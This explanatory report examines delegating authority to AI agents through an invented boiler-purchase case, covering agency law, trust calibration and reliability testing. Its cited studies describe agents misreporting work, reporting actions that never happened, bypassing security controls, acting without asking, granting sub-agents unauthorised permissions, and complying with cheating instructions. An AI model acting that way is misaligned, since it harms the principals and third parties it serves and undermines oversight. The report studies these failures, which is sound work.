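# Trusting AI Agents with Delegated Authority: The Technical and Legal Gaps

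## What it means to give an AI agent authority

An AI agent is a computer system, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as producing text. It can search websites, fill in forms, write to strangers and pay for things. People and organisations have begun to let such systems act for them. This raises questions that merchants and lawyers have long asked about human representatives: what may the representative do, how can anyone else tell, and who pays when the representative exceeds that authority? Computer scientists who study security and groups of interacting programs have worked on parts of the problem. Lawyers have too, mainly through the law of agency, the rules for one person acting for another.

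Suppose Maria's boiler fails, and she tells her AI agent to have it replaced and to spend at most $3,000. The agent engages a second AI agent to find installers, then accepts an offer of $2,800. The offer's terms add a two-year maintenance plan at $25 a month, or $600 in total, so the agreement on its face commits Maria to $3,400.

Maria's bill is $400 above what she allowed, even though the agent found an installer and the boiler costs less than the limit. Nobody cheated and no software crashed, and a reasonable person could side with either Maria or the installer.

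### Who is who, and what the agent may do

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from other language-model software by a loop in which the system plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) add in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an agent deals directly with the world, for instance with a booking site, whereas a chatbot deals only with its user. They also note that an agent, unlike traditional software, can adapt to incomplete instructions. Maria's instruction left out nearly everything, including brands, warranties, servicing and whether the $3,000 covered the installation alone or everything she would owe as a result.

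Maria is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The installer, the website that shows the offer and the bank that moves the money are third parties, a term for anyone else who deals with the agent or is affected by its actions. Delegation means handing over a job together with the authority to do it. Maria's agent delegated part of the job to a second agent, so authority passes from Maria to her agent to the second agent in a delegation chain.

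Authority is what Maria has entitled the agent to do. It is easily confused with permission, which is what a computer system will technically allow the holder of a credential to do. A credential is a piece of data, such as a signed token, that the system accepts as proof of identity or permission. Suppose the agent can charge a card with a $10,000 limit. The payment system will let the purchase through, and the installer's website will accept a click on "agree" from anyone who reaches that step. The agent therefore has permission to spend up to $10,000, but its authority, on the natural reading of what Maria told it, stops at $3,000. That amount is part of the authority's scope, which is the set of limits on actions, amounts, parties and time.

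The two can also differ in the opposite direction, as when Maria wants her agent to log in to her account with a retailer that blocks automated visitors. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on property and investment incentives, points out that such an agent draws its authority from the account holder and has no separate agreement with the platform. It is legally unsettled whether she may use an agent to exercise rights she already holds, and the paper calls this the delegation gap.

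Maria's agent would have passed a security check on admission, so such a check would not have helped her. The survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) notes that, in agent networks generally, a legitimate and capable agent that was properly admitted can still misunderstand the scope of its task or pass on more permissions than its principal intended. A principal typically delegates an objective, which does not authorize every action the agent might infer to be useful.

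*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, calls this complaint "delegation regret". The output is not wrong, but the user is dissatisfied because the agent acted outside the boundary she had in mind. The students' trust also varied by task, and they seemed to withdraw it more because an action was irreversible and visible to outsiders than because of the stakes alone. This is thin evidence about homeowners, but accepting an installer's offer is also hard to take back and visible to an outsider.

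### Why delegation is more than splitting up a task

Maria's job is easy to split into steps: list the local installers, get quotes, compare them, accept one and pay. But those steps don't specify who may commit Maria's money, or when. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), builds its definition of delegation around what such a list omits. It defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, sets roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear and includes some means of establishing trust between the parties. In the boiler case, authority is the power to accept an offer. Responsibility would include reading the terms first, and accountability means having to explain the outcome and make good any harm afterwards. The $3,000 is a boundary. Maria presumably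 intended not to end up owing more than that, but she expressed this intent worse than the other elements.

Tomašev and colleagues think existing methods fall well short of this definition because they rely on simple heuristics and cope badly with unexpected failures. They also list features of a task that affect how much care is needed in delegating it, and two matter a good deal to Maria. Verifiability is how hard and costly it is to check the outcome. Maria can easily check that the boiler heats water, but checking a contract for unwelcome terms takes a careful reader. Reversibility is how far one can undo the effects. A draft reply to an installer is far easier to undo than an acceptance.

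The idea comes from Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), who observed in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* that one of the main notions of "agent" rests on the phrase "on behalf of", and argued that this phrase needs a theory of delegation. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) set out that theory in detail in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. A client A delegates to a contractor B when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes it in A's own plan. They write this as Delegates(A B x), where the task x is a pair (α, g): an action α and the resulting state of the world g. Delegating an action also delegates some result of it, and delegating a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, though A may not know which. Maria delegated a result, a new boiler for no more than $3,000, and one of the actions taken to get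 it was accepting a maintenance plan she had never heard of.

Delegation can be "close" or "open", depending on how much A specifies. In close delegation, A specifies the task completely and B merely executes it. In open delegation, A specifies little more than the result. B must then find a plan and sometimes choose between alternatives, so A has also delegated some of the deciding. Falcone and Castelfranchi explain that A often lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge needed for a full specification. Maria, for example, needs an agent largely because she does not know every installer's terms. They also note that the more intelligent and autonomous B is, the more likely B is to deliver something other than what A expected.

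The maintenance plan may be an example of what their theory calls "overhelp", in which B goes beyond what A delegated while leaving A's plan unchanged. The agent's planning step may have produced the conclusion that a new boiler needs servicing and that $25 a month is cheap, or the clause may have played no part in its choice. Maria cannot tell which from the invoice. She might have caught the clause if she had kept what the theory calls control, the check on whether the delegated action has succeeded. A client can keep that check, give it to the contractor or someone else, or drop it. Often the choice stays implicit, as it did with Maria.

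The theory has two gaps that matter here. It deals with conflicts that come from B's willingness to help and expressly excludes cases where B has goals of its own, so it would not cover an agent whose supplier earned a commission on maintenance plans. It also covers only A and B, leaving out the installer, who has to decide whether to believe B. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) identifies much the same omissions in computer science at large. It says that computer science and law both recognise the problem of incomplete instructions and both have robust ideas about keeping an agent to what the principal wants. But computer science, it argues, has neglected loyalty and the position of third parties, which are central to the law of agency.

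### Three relations of trust

Trust is one party's willingness to rely on another at the risk of being harmed. Trustworthiness is whether the other party deserves that reliance. Maria can trust an agent that does not deserve it, or refuse to trust one that does. Her trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is at the task.

Chandrasekharan (2002), writing about software agents long before language models, quotes Diego Gambetta's often-repeated definition of trust as the subjective probability that another will perform an action, estimated before one can monitor the action and when it affects what one does oneself. The paper also reports Castelfranchi's breakdown of trust into beliefs, chiefly that the other party is competent and willing, and that one has to rely on it or does better by relying on it. These beliefs come in degrees, but Maria must either give the agent the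 job or keep it, so she needs a threshold for how strong they must be before she delegates.

Those are beliefs that a principal forms about her delegate. Maria needs to know whether the agent is good at this kind of purchase, whether it will keep to the limit when the limit is vague, and whether she will find out in time if it does not. (What she can infer from her experience of human helpers is a difficult matter in itself.)

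The installer, by contrast, hardly cares whether the agent is good at comparing boilers. Before he orders parts and sends a crew, he wants to know that the agent is acting for a real customer, that she allowed it to accept this offer on these terms, and that someone will pay if she objects. He can't learn any of this from the agent's record of serving its principals, even if that record is perfect. He also can't rely much on the reputation of the underlying model because, as Chan and colleagues note, one model runs as many instances, each with its own user, history and tools, and those instances may behave differently.

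Each agent needs reason to trust the other. Maria's agent needs evidence that the second agent searched properly and does not favour installers who pay its operator. The second agent needs evidence that the request comes from someone entitled to make it. Maria's confidence in her own agent does not settle either question, because trust is not transitive. If A trusts B and B trusts C, it does not follow that A trusts C, though Chandrasekharan allows that a recommendation from B may make it more likely. Tomašev and colleagues worry that if every agent in a long chain complies with any request that breaks no hard rule, a small mismatch of intent at the top will pass all the way down without anyone questioning it.

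The possible grounds for trust depend on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. Inside a single organisation, trust rests on provenance, since one body deploys every agent. Where several organisations have joined a common framework, the framework mediates trust. On the open internet, distrust is the default, and there is no trust without verification. Maria is in this third setting if the second agent belongs to a company she has never dealt with and no common framework covers them both.

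Maria's case is somewhat ahead of common practice. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in 2026, they found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design, and that customer-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict guardrails. They also found that consumers' own agents were beginning to use services that companies had built for people. An installer with an online booking page may therefore deal with an agent like Maria's before considering whether he wants to.

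### What legal completeness means

Whether Maria owes $3,400, $2,800 or nothing is a legal question, as is whether the agent's supplier or the second agent's operator owes her anything. Legal completeness means how far the law already settles, for each act an agent can do, whom the act binds, who is liable for it and who can enforce it. This is a working term, not an established doctrine, though it is related to the scholarly theory of incomplete law. The law may be quite complete about paying a fixed price from a shop's catalogue and much less complete about accepting unusual terms through another agent.

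The closest idea in recent writing on AI agents is the "legal attribution gap" that Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for the agent, under what legal authority it acted, whether anyone validly granted that authority, or what rights and obligations attach to its activity and outputs. In their account, the gap concerns both who owns the value an agent produces and who answers for the harm.

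That much is persuasive, and Maria's installer would recognise it. Blycha and colleagues go further and claim that existing legal infrastructure cannot manage the risks at all. That claim supports the architecture they propose, which includes a registry of agents. But their footnotes cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, so the law sometimes has an answer. A missing rule is also a different problem from missing evidence, because a court may know who should pay under a given set of facts but have no record from which to establish those facts. Legal completeness includes enforcement, so both problems weaken it.

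### Why good behaviour is not enough for strangers

Much research on safe agents tries to improve the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions or resist manipulation. Chan and colleagues accept that this is useful but argue that it cannot be enough. Resistance to manipulation is hard to achieve, so a company may need further assurance before it lets agents do valuable work. Even good training also does not give a stranger anyone to turn to when something goes wrong. They therefore call for "agent infrastructure", which means technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with others. They compare this to road safety, which requires infrastructure such as traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras as well as driver training.

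Identity binding, as they call it, is the infrastructure most directly relevant to the installer's problem. It authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate and a registry link a car to its driver. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when someone has a claim to pursue. Counterparties might be more willing to deal with agents if they had this recourse.

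Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity can endanger people and deter whistleblowers, and that an identifier for agents is of little use until other parties recognise it. A certificate may also be less reliable than it seems. They cite evidence that websites carrying one well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. In Maria's case, identity binding could show the installer that she exists and that the agent is hers, but he could still know nothing about the $3,000.

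Funders have since taken up the subject. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, announced a $10m joint call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org. The announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, explains that markets will solve some of the problems of agents that belong to different principals, but others will "fall through the gaps". The part of the call on infrastructure, *Strengthening Agent Infrastructure*, seeks work on topics including identity and admission control for agents, ways for an agent to prove the scope of its authorisation, reputation systems that resist gaming, dispute resolution, and delegation with limits that narrow as authority passes on and that the principal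 can verifiably revoke. ARIA also has its own programme, *Scaling Trust*, with nearly £50m in funding.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is evidence of what informed people think is missing. It focuses on testing and strengthening protocols already in use, on the grounds that widely adopted ones will be hard to displace. Projects run for one to two years, so results will take time. The call also rules out research that aims to advocate specific policy or legislation, so it will fund work on the technical half of Maria's problem and leave the legal half largely to others.

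### The order in which the problems arise

A delegation like Maria's raises problems in sequence, and a mistake at an early step tends to cause someone a loss later. Maria first has to decide whether to trust an AI agent with this kind of job. Testing the agent can inform that decision, which differs from deciding whether to trust a person. She then has to state what the agent may do, precisely enough to settle whether the $3,000 includes a maintenance plan. The agent has to prove its authority to the installer and pass a limited part of that authority to a second agent, which it may not have dealt with before. Once it has accepted the offer, the legal questions are whether the acceptance binds Maria and, if someone loses money, how to trace the cause and who should pay. One can judge how complete the law is, what its gaps prevent agents from doing for society, and which kinds of authority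 are safe to delegate now only after answering all these questions.

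## Trusting a person and trusting an AI agent

Maria could instead give the boiler job to a person, such as a property manager. She may know as little about how well he reads a contract as she knows about the agent. People routinely give jobs like this to near-strangers because they have protections besides the stranger's skill. Most of these protections depend on the delegate being one continuous person with something to lose.

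| What supports trust | In a human delegate | In an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | The same man answers the phone today and next year. | Weak. The supplier can copy the agent, change its model or tools, or switch it off, and the product name may never change. |
| Reputation | His record follows him, and a bad one costs him work. | Partial. A record describes the version and set-up that earned it, and a supplier can relaunch a poor agent under a new name. |
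| Own assets | He or his insurer can pay for a mistake. | No. The agent owns nothing, so compensation has to come from the people and companies around it. |
| Exposure to sanctions | He can lose the client, his licence or a lawsuit. | Only indirectly. Switching the agent off prevents further harm but compensates nobody, and any fine lands on a company. |
| Duty of loyalty | Agency law obliges him to put Maria's interests before his own. | The agent itself owes no such duty. Maria depends on how its supplier built it and on what the supplier owes her. |
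| Shared understanding of unstated limits | He probably knows that a spending limit covers what she will owe later. | Partial. The model's training data are full of such customs, but Maria cannot assume that the agent will apply them to her case. |

The table makes people look slightly more trustworthy than they are, since property managers also take kickbacks and go bankrupt. Copying can also help Maria. Two copies of an agent with the same set-up share most of their strengths, so she can learn about one by trying the other, whereas one manager's good work is weak evidence about his colleague. But copies also share weaknesses, so if the agent tends to overlook maintenance plans, it will overlook them for every customer at once.

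An agent has no assets or licence to lose, but the company behind it may have both, and much of what looks like trust in an agent is trust in its supplier. That works less well for unstated limits, because the supplier is not there when the agent reads the installer's terms. A property manager who noticed a $600 maintenance plan would probably ring Maria, but an agent might not. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation for a gap in experience or standing wide enough to hinder communication. The senior person assumes too much knowledge and gives a vague request, and the junior one keeps his doubts to himself. Tomašev and colleagues expect both problems with AI agents, the second because models tend to agree with users and follow instructions.

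They are fairly unconcerned about the loyalty of current agents. They think most arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models behaved strategically when under evaluation. They expect loyalty to become more of a problem once agents routinely act for other people and companies with undisclosed objectives, as Maria's second agent already does.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See's 2004 account of trust in automation is the usual starting point for asking how much trust is right. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as centring on appropriate reliance. The account treats both too much trust and too little as errors. Maria gets a maintenance plan she did not want if she trusts her agent too much. If she trusts it too little, she spends several evenings phoning installers, and that time is easy to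 overlook because she is not billed for it.

Lee and See traced trust to how people perceive a system's performance, process and purpose, which are roughly what it achieves, how it works and what its makers built it for. Maria can observe a little of the agent's performance when the quotes arrive. She sees almost nothing of its process, and she has to take its purpose on faith, including whether anyone earns a commission. Tomašev and colleagues add that a delegator needs a realistic view of her own abilities, since she could always do the job herself. If Maria never reads terms and conditions, an agent that misses one bad clause in ten may still be an improvement.

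The amount of trust a job requires depends on what failure costs. Suppose that delegating saves Maria effort worth $100 if the agent gets the job right, and costs her $600, the price of the plan, if it doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gets it right. Delegating pays on average only if 100*p* is greater than 600(1 − *p*), which means *p* must exceed 600/700, or about 86%. If she could cancel the plan for a $50 fee, the threshold would fall to 50/150, or about 33%. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is therefore worth using only in the second case. In either case, Maria only needs to estimate *p* well enough to tell whether it exceeds the threshold.

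People do seem to act on such estimates. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that an AI would be correct were substantially more likely to delegate to it, in tasks involving grammar, travel and questions about images. The link was weakest for images, where people delegated a lot anyway. Knowing more about AI had no reliable effect on how much they delegated. A wrong belief about an AI's accuracy is therefore likely to lead to a wrong decision about whether to delegate. How confident the agent sounds won't reliably correct that belief, because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong.

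### Human and machine delegates compared

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on cheating, in four main studies, and compares human with AI delegates. In the first study, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so misreporting a one as a six earned an extra five cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed by writing a rule for each outcome, choosing example reports for it to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

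About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to roughly 75% with explicit rules, 50% with example data and 15% with the dial. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate and found nearly the same figures. About half of them delegated, regardless of the interface. Counting any dial setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating makes the drop to 15% look larger than it otherwise might, but the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues measured honesty by the reported rolls. They attribute the results to vague instructions, which let people profit from dishonesty without having to spell it out.

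Those two studies compare people with programs they have set up. The third added human delegates: 390 principals wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person and for a language model, and 975 other participants had a financial incentive to carry them out. The principals asked for cheating at about the same rate in both cases. The fourth study replaced dice with earnings that participants had to declare for a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. Participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from people.

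Across the two studies, human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. Reminders about honesty reduced the models' compliance unevenly, and explicitly banning the specific act at the end of the principal's instruction worked best. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all several generations old by late 2026, so their rates are a poor guide to current agents, while the human rates are probably less outdated.

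A human delegate's reluctance to cheat protects outsiders, often from the principal. If Maria wanted to mislead the installer about the state of her pipework, a property manager might refuse, and the installer benefits from that possibility without knowing it. He can't count on the same reluctance in an AI agent unless its supplier has built it in.

After doing the task themselves and delegating it to a person and to an AI agent, 74% of participants in each of the last two studies said they would rather do it themselves in future, as did most of those who had cheated. The task was short and dull and offered a temptation to cheat, so this is weak evidence about boilers, where doing the work oneself takes days.

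People also delegate without telling the other side. Participants in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* handed over about 41% of their decisions to a language model when their counterparts could not tell whether they faced a person or a model. They expected others to do the same. The counterparts' uncertainty did not reduce payoffs, which is mildly reassuring for anyone in the installer's position, although the experiment did not involve ordering parts.

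When asked about hypothetical tasks, people tend to prefer delegating part of the work to an AI agent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 possible uses in nine areas of life, with each person judging one scenario per area. Participants who trusted the agent more, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less. In their own words, many were happy for the agent to do most of the work as long as a person kept some oversight or the final say. These are stated preferences, and people may behave differently when they have a real task to delegate.

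None of these studies gave people Maria's choice between a human and an AI agent of equal skill for the same purchase. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) did control for skill, by showing participants a chart of their prospective delegate's past performance and programming the algorithm to perform exactly as well as the people in the room. Any preference then had to come from whether the delegate was a person or an algorithm. Nobody appears to have used this control with a current AI agent and a contract to accept.

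### Regretting a job done well

The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?*, the source of the term "delegation regret", did use a real agent, OpenClaw, which can run commands, write files and send messages on its user's machine. All were computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech, and none had used OpenClaw before. They gave it five jobs using made-up documents: find a tuition deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan two busy days, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit.

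*Assistant or Actor?* reports average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, of 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks. The gap was wider for participants' wish to be asked first, which was 4.65 for the email and 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. Every participant objected that the agent had sent the email without a preview or confirmation. Eight were also surprised that it had saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it, though the schedule was useful. The assignment check had the highest stakes but drew no such reaction, presumably because the agent only named a file and left the student to submit it.

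The study describes the regretted actions as unauthorised, but this is debatable for the email, since the task was to have the agent draft *and send* it. One participant acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought something should have stopped it from doing so until a person had reviewed the text. A fairer reading may be that people who say "send it" often mean "send it once I have seen it". Maria's "have it replaced" could easily carry the same unstated condition.

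The drop in trust may have other explanations. The students also rated the email the least successful result, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so some of their distrust may be about quality. The email also differed from the assignment check in several ways, including its audience and whether anyone could take it back, and the study acknowledges that its design cannot separate their effects. Separating them would take an experiment that varied one feature at a time, with participants who are not all computer science students.

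### Failures that users notice, and failures they may not

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for the same kind of mismatch on a far larger scale. They define an agentic delegation failure as an agent doing a job for a user in a way the user did not expect. The definition excludes outages, general complaints and cases where the agent cannot do the job at all.

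The research team collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 users from eight Reddit communities on AI agents, covering January 2025 to June 2026. A researcher first read posts until she had 15 descriptions of failures from each community, and the team sorted those 120 into categories. A language model then searched increasingly large samples for kinds of failure missing from the list. This added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups. The team called the result MANDATE, an acronym drawn from the groups' names.

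A second automated pass labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, under 3% of the total. On 95 posts that two researchers labelled by hand, about 95% of the labels it assigned were correct, but it missed about a third of the labels it should have assigned. The table gives each group's share of the failures found, with an invented example from Maria's case.

| Group | Categories | Share of reported failures | What it might look like for Maria |
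|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 4 | 17.3% | The agent reports comparing six quotes when it compared two. |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 6 | 15.7% | It accepts an offer without asking her. |
| Social norm violation | 4 | 6.8% | It calls a mediocre offer excellent. |
| Deceptive optimization | 1 | 1.9% | It keeps the price under $3,000 by moving cost into a monthly plan. |
| Adherence failure | 4 | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction to use only local firms. |
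| Termination and resource failure | 3 | 29.0% | It searches for days, running up fees and getting nowhere. |
| Exposure of information | 1 | 2.5% | It tells installers how much she is willing to pay. |

The shares show what people post about, not how often agents fail in each way, and Mittal and colleagues never meant them to measure failure rates. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and most of these communities discuss programming. The list also leaves out failures that no user noticed, because it is built from users' complaints.

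To learn more about how often these failures happen, they ran a second study in July and August 2026 with 73 people who used agents often. About 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. They first asked participants to recall an occasion when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific delegation failure. Those failures covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether the same thing had ever happened to them.

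With these prompts, at least one participant reported experiencing each category. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, though no participant had mentioned it unprompted. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent give in to the user against the evidence. Far fewer had seen an agent bypass a security control (five of 17) or expose information (one of 14). The ranking of categories by these answers had practically no correlation with their ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and none with what participants recalled unprompted.

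Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, failures rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Those rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security, taking a consequential step without asking, giving sub-agents work or permissions the user had not authorised, and reporting actions that never took place. Two of these closely fit Maria's case, in which her agent accepted an offer without asking and had already brought in a second agent.

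This result reflects people's perceptions, not a test that planted failures and counted how many of them users caught. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Raters may also have judged a failure to be worse because it would stay hidden, in which case the two scales partly measure the same thing. Even so, the pattern weakens the common advice to start using an agent and see how it goes, because if the ratings are even roughly right, the failures users notice will mostly be minor.

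### Before the first delegation, and after the five-hundredth

Maria has no experience of her agent buying anything expensive, and she can't easily learn from other people's experience. She could read forums, but how often people complain about a failure is almost no guide to how often users encounter it. She could ask a friend who uses agents daily, but the friend may not recall most of what has gone wrong. Newcomers also seem to judge failures differently. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, people who found a failure plausible but had never experienced it rated it 0.6 points out of 5 more serious than people who had. They also thought it harder to notice and were less willing to delegate after it. Maria could therefore be too wary of the agent in general and still not know to ask about recurring charges.

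Experience may partly correct an exaggerated fear, but people can only report failures they noticed. Someone whose agent has overstepped several times without their noticing will count as having no experience of it, and the failures participants had met most often were the ones rated easier to notice. The effect of experience also depends on how easily the mistakes could be undone. One participant discarded everything the agent had changed in a piece of software, redid the work by hand, and called the failure only slightly serious. Programmers can compare versions and restore the old one. Someone who learns from such work that agents' mistakes are just a nuisance is right about software, but the lesson may not hold when an agent has accepted an offer.

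According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

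That is plausible, but the figures allow for other explanations. The product asks for approval by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that some users may simply have taken a while to change the setting. People who were disappointed with the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The data also come from one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software. Maria will buy perhaps three boilers in her life, so she'll never develop the instincts of someone who has watched an agent work several hundred times.

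Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of its plans. Anthropic also had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

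Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to make human review look poor. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, and people guarding their own files might do better. The decline over a session is still easy to believe, because a person who sees fifty harmless requests learns that most requests are harmless but learns almost nothing about how to spot the rare harmful one.

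An agent's explanations of its work can also mislead users. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same for language models, but people could again tell good answers from bad when they had a source to check or an inconsistency to notice. If Maria's agent writes "I chose this offer because it was the best value", she becomes more confident in the choice but has little to help her judge it. A link to the installer's full terms would be more useful to her.

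Lessons from experience with agents can also go out of date. Mittal and colleagues found that the share of Reddit complaints about agents failing to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over 18 months, while complaints about agents running on without result increased. This suggests that someone who learned what to watch for in early 2025 would have needed to watch for somewhat different problems by mid-2026, although shares of complaints don't measure how often agents fail.

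### Whether trust should carry over

Suppose the agent has booked Maria's restaurants and train tickets for a year without a mistake, and she is deciding whether that record should count in favour of letting it buy a boiler. Researchers have begun to study how people make such judgements. *Assistant or Actor?* cites work by Biswas and colleagues in which users carried their expectations of a multi-purpose AI system from one task to the next and revised them only cautiously, so early impressions had a lasting influence. The students' own ratings suggest a limit to this, since their trust fell sharply at the email whatever they thought of the agent elsewhere. People may transfer their view of an agent's competence but decide afresh how much freedom to give it. Neither result shows whether the transfer is *justified*, which depends on how well success at booking tables predicts success at reading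 contracts.

A change of model raises a similar problem, but none of the studies described here replaced the model partway through to see what users did. Anthropic's figures weakly suggest that users may extend to each new version the trust they gave the last one. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the time Claude Code worked without stopping in the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jump or dip when new models came out. These figures cover only a small fraction of turns, however, and don't show what any individual user did. The question hardly arises with a human delegate such as a property manager, who remains the same person from one day to the next.

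We also don't know how often people catch the serious failures, or how well habits formed in programming transfer to purchases and contracts. Mittal and colleagues looked at 214 landmarks of research on their 23 kinds of failure, such as influential papers, benchmarks and workshops. Only 20 dealt with an agent acting for a user and judged by that user's expectations, though the search was surely incomplete, as they acknowledge. This work also leaves out the installer. The users in these studies judged agents that worked for them, and no one asked a seller what it would take to trust an agent that works for somebody else.

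## Testing an agent before giving it authority

Maria has no record of expensive purchases to judge the agent by, so someone could test it first, more likely the supplier than Maria. The amount of testing needed depends on how much a failure would cost.

### How low the failure rate must be

The 86% success rate that Maria needs for the boiler is one case of a general rule. If a success is worth *G* to the principal, a failure costs *L* and the probability of failure is *q*, delegating pays on average only if

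*q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

For the boiler, *G* is $100 and *L* is $600, so the failure rate must be below one in seven, or about 14%. If she also wants the agent to pay the deposit on a house, this would save her the same $100 of effort, but a payment to the wrong account would cost her $99,900. The failure rate for deposits must therefore be below 100/100,000, or 0.1%.

The rule gives a dollar lost the same weight as a dollar gained. If losing $99,900 would ruin Maria, she should demand an even lower failure rate.

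### How many clean trials that takes

Suppose testers run the agent *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *q* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which that chance is 5%, so (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

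The testers need about 20 clean trials to get the bound below 14%, and about 3,000 for the house deposit. One failure raises these totals to about 32 and 4,700.

The 95% standard is a convention, and it is stricter than the decision rule, which uses only the average failure rate. If Maria initially considered every failure rate equally likely, her average estimate after *n* clean trials would be 1/(*n* + 2). Six clean trials would then be enough for the boiler and about 1,000 for the deposit. No household will run 1,000 practice deposits, so even under the decision rule she would have to rely on someone else's tests.

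An agent must be much more reliable at each step when a job has many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without error only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To stay within Maria's 14% over ten steps, it would need to get each step right about 98.5% of the time, or about 99.99% of the time for the deposit. These figures assume that steps fail independently and that the agent never corrects its own mistakes. Agents sometimes recover, but Reid and colleagues point out that early errors in a long plan can make every later step worse.

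### What repeated trials have found

In published tests, agents fail long before the three-thousandth trial. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, had agents repeat the same tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work such as using websites and office software. An agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore solved about 42% of the tasks in some runs and failed them in others.

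One cause is that language models choose their words partly at random. But three smaller models remained inconsistent after the researchers removed that randomness, and one of them did worse. Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. However, they took those details from the scoring program, and Maria has no such program to consult for details she forgot to include.

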